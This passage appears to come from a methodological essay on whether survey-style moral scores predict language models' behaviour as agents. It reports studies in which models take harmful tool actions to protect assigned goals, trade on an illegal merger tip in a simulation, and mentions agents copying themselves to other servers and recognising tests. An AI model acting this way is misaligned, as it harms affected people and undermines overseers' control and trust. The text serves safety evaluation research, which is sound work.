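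According to *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but often complied when a user asked for help with them. This mismatch is not necessarily a contradiction, since a person might disapprove of an act and still think others are free to do it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates some of these issues by asking whether it is right to report wrongdoing, whether people do report it and whether the model would.

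The closest agreement between choice and action comes from Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave Qwen2.5 32B, an older open model, conflicts in which it could achieve an assigned goal only by causing harm. The model's one-token choice almost perfectly predicted whether it then took the harmful action with a tool. This may partly be because the model was staying consistent with the answer it had just given.

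Jaipersaud and Creager averaged over variants of each prompt, as a template study does, but kept different kinds of task separate. Adding a fictional story to the conflicts made the model more likely to refuse but largely preserved the order of the conflicts. A researcher could therefore use a short survey to find which conflicts are most likely to lead this model to cause harm, but the survey would not give the right probability for any of them.

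In the most realistic version, the model had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox. It caused harm less often there, mainly because it never reached a decision. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harm into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decision}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decision})$$

Two models could each cause harm in 10% of mailbox runs, with the first making a decision in every run and choosing harm in 10% of them, and the second making a decision in only 20% of runs and choosing harm in half of those. A two-option template forces a decision, so it can estimate only how often a model chooses harm when it decides. In a survey using such templates, the second model would look five times as dangerous as the first, even though both cause harm equally often in the mailbox.

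Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give general reasons to expect such differences. An agent receives long, messy inputs instead of a short description, makes its own plans instead of picking an option, and responds to the results of its earlier actions. The software around it also changes how it reasons, for instance by giving it a memory. The questionnaires they criticise include the dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' survey. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply in autonomous agents.

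Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averaging helps, because behaviours often differ in kind and not in degree. For example, an agent either copies itself to another server or does not, so a score of 0.3 does not correspond to any action. This objection is correct if the score is meant to predict what the agent will do on a particular occasion, but too strong if it is only meant to predict how often the agent will do something. They accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

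### Tests of behaviour also depend on wording

A test of behaviour can be as sensitive to wording as a survey. In one simulation, a model manages investments for a company close to bankruptcy and receives an illegal tip about a merger. Seven models faced the original scenario and 36 variations, with 300 trials of each. Three of them went from never breaking the law to breaking it in 70–88% of trials after surface edits to the prompt. The Claude and GPT models refused to trade on the tip.

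Some edits may have changed more than surface wording. One rewrite replaced "a reliable source" with "a contact", which could make the tip less tempting. But changing the company's name also had a large effect. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 43% of trials when the company was called "Meridian Partners" and in 88% when it was called "Phoenix Asset Management". The sampling error in each figure is only two or three percentage points.

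A researcher who used only one version of this scenario to validate a moral score could therefore get a misleading result. Suppose another model broke the law in 60% of trials under both names. Llama would seem the more law-abiding of the two at Meridian and the less law-abiding at Phoenix. A good moral score would fail to predict one of these results, and a worthless score could match the other by luck. The researcher therefore needs to average the behavioural measure over wordings too.

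An averaged score that predicts a model's behaviour in realistic tasks is better evidence of a moral disposition than one that only agrees with another survey. Two surveys can share errors because both may name the options, highlight the moral issue and look like a test. A realistic task has fewer of these features, so a correlation between score and behaviour is less likely to come from a shared bias. Some shared bias may remain, since a model can also recognise a simulated task as a test.

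### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would test one narrow score, such as a model's willingness to falsify a record for a good outcome. The researchers would fix the dilemmas, wordings and weights before collecting data. They would present each dilemma in several formats, pairing each version with a flipped one to balance any bias towards particular letters, positions or the answer "yes". They would report refusals separately.

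The behavioural test would use new situations, preferably written by different people. For example, an agent might have to file a safety report when giving the true figures would lead to the closure of a useful clinic. It would get no list of options and no hint that the test concerns honesty. Each situation would have several wordings and a matching version without the temptation, as in Reblitz-Richardson's study. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is a related precedent in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

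The researchers would score the agent's conduct from what it entered in the record wherever possible, because relying on language models as judges is risky. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings.

Lin recommends registering the measurement plan in advance, because data are so easy to collect that researchers can try many prompts and report the one that works. The plan should include a specific predicted correlation. For example, researchers who expect a true correlation of 0.6, with reliabilities of 0.8 for the survey and 0.7 for the behaviour, should predict an observed correlation of about 0.45. The table shows what they could learn from two designs.

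| Design | 95% interval if the result is 0.45 | 95% interval if the result is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 models, each with one survey score and one behaviour score | 0.22 to 0.63 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| One model, with 200 situations in both survey and task form | 0.33 to 0.55 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

The 60-model design tests whether the score ranks models, and the 200-situation design tests whether it ranks situations within one model. A result of 0.10 in either design would contradict the prediction, provided the two measures were as reliable as planned. The intervals for 60 models also depend on the models not being closely related.

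The score should also predict conduct better than simpler measures, including the answer to a single template, the refusal rate and how often the model says "yes" to neutral questions. If one template predicted falsified records just as well, averaging would add nothing. The researchers would also have little reason to call the score a measure of honesty if the refusal rate predicted falsified records equally well.
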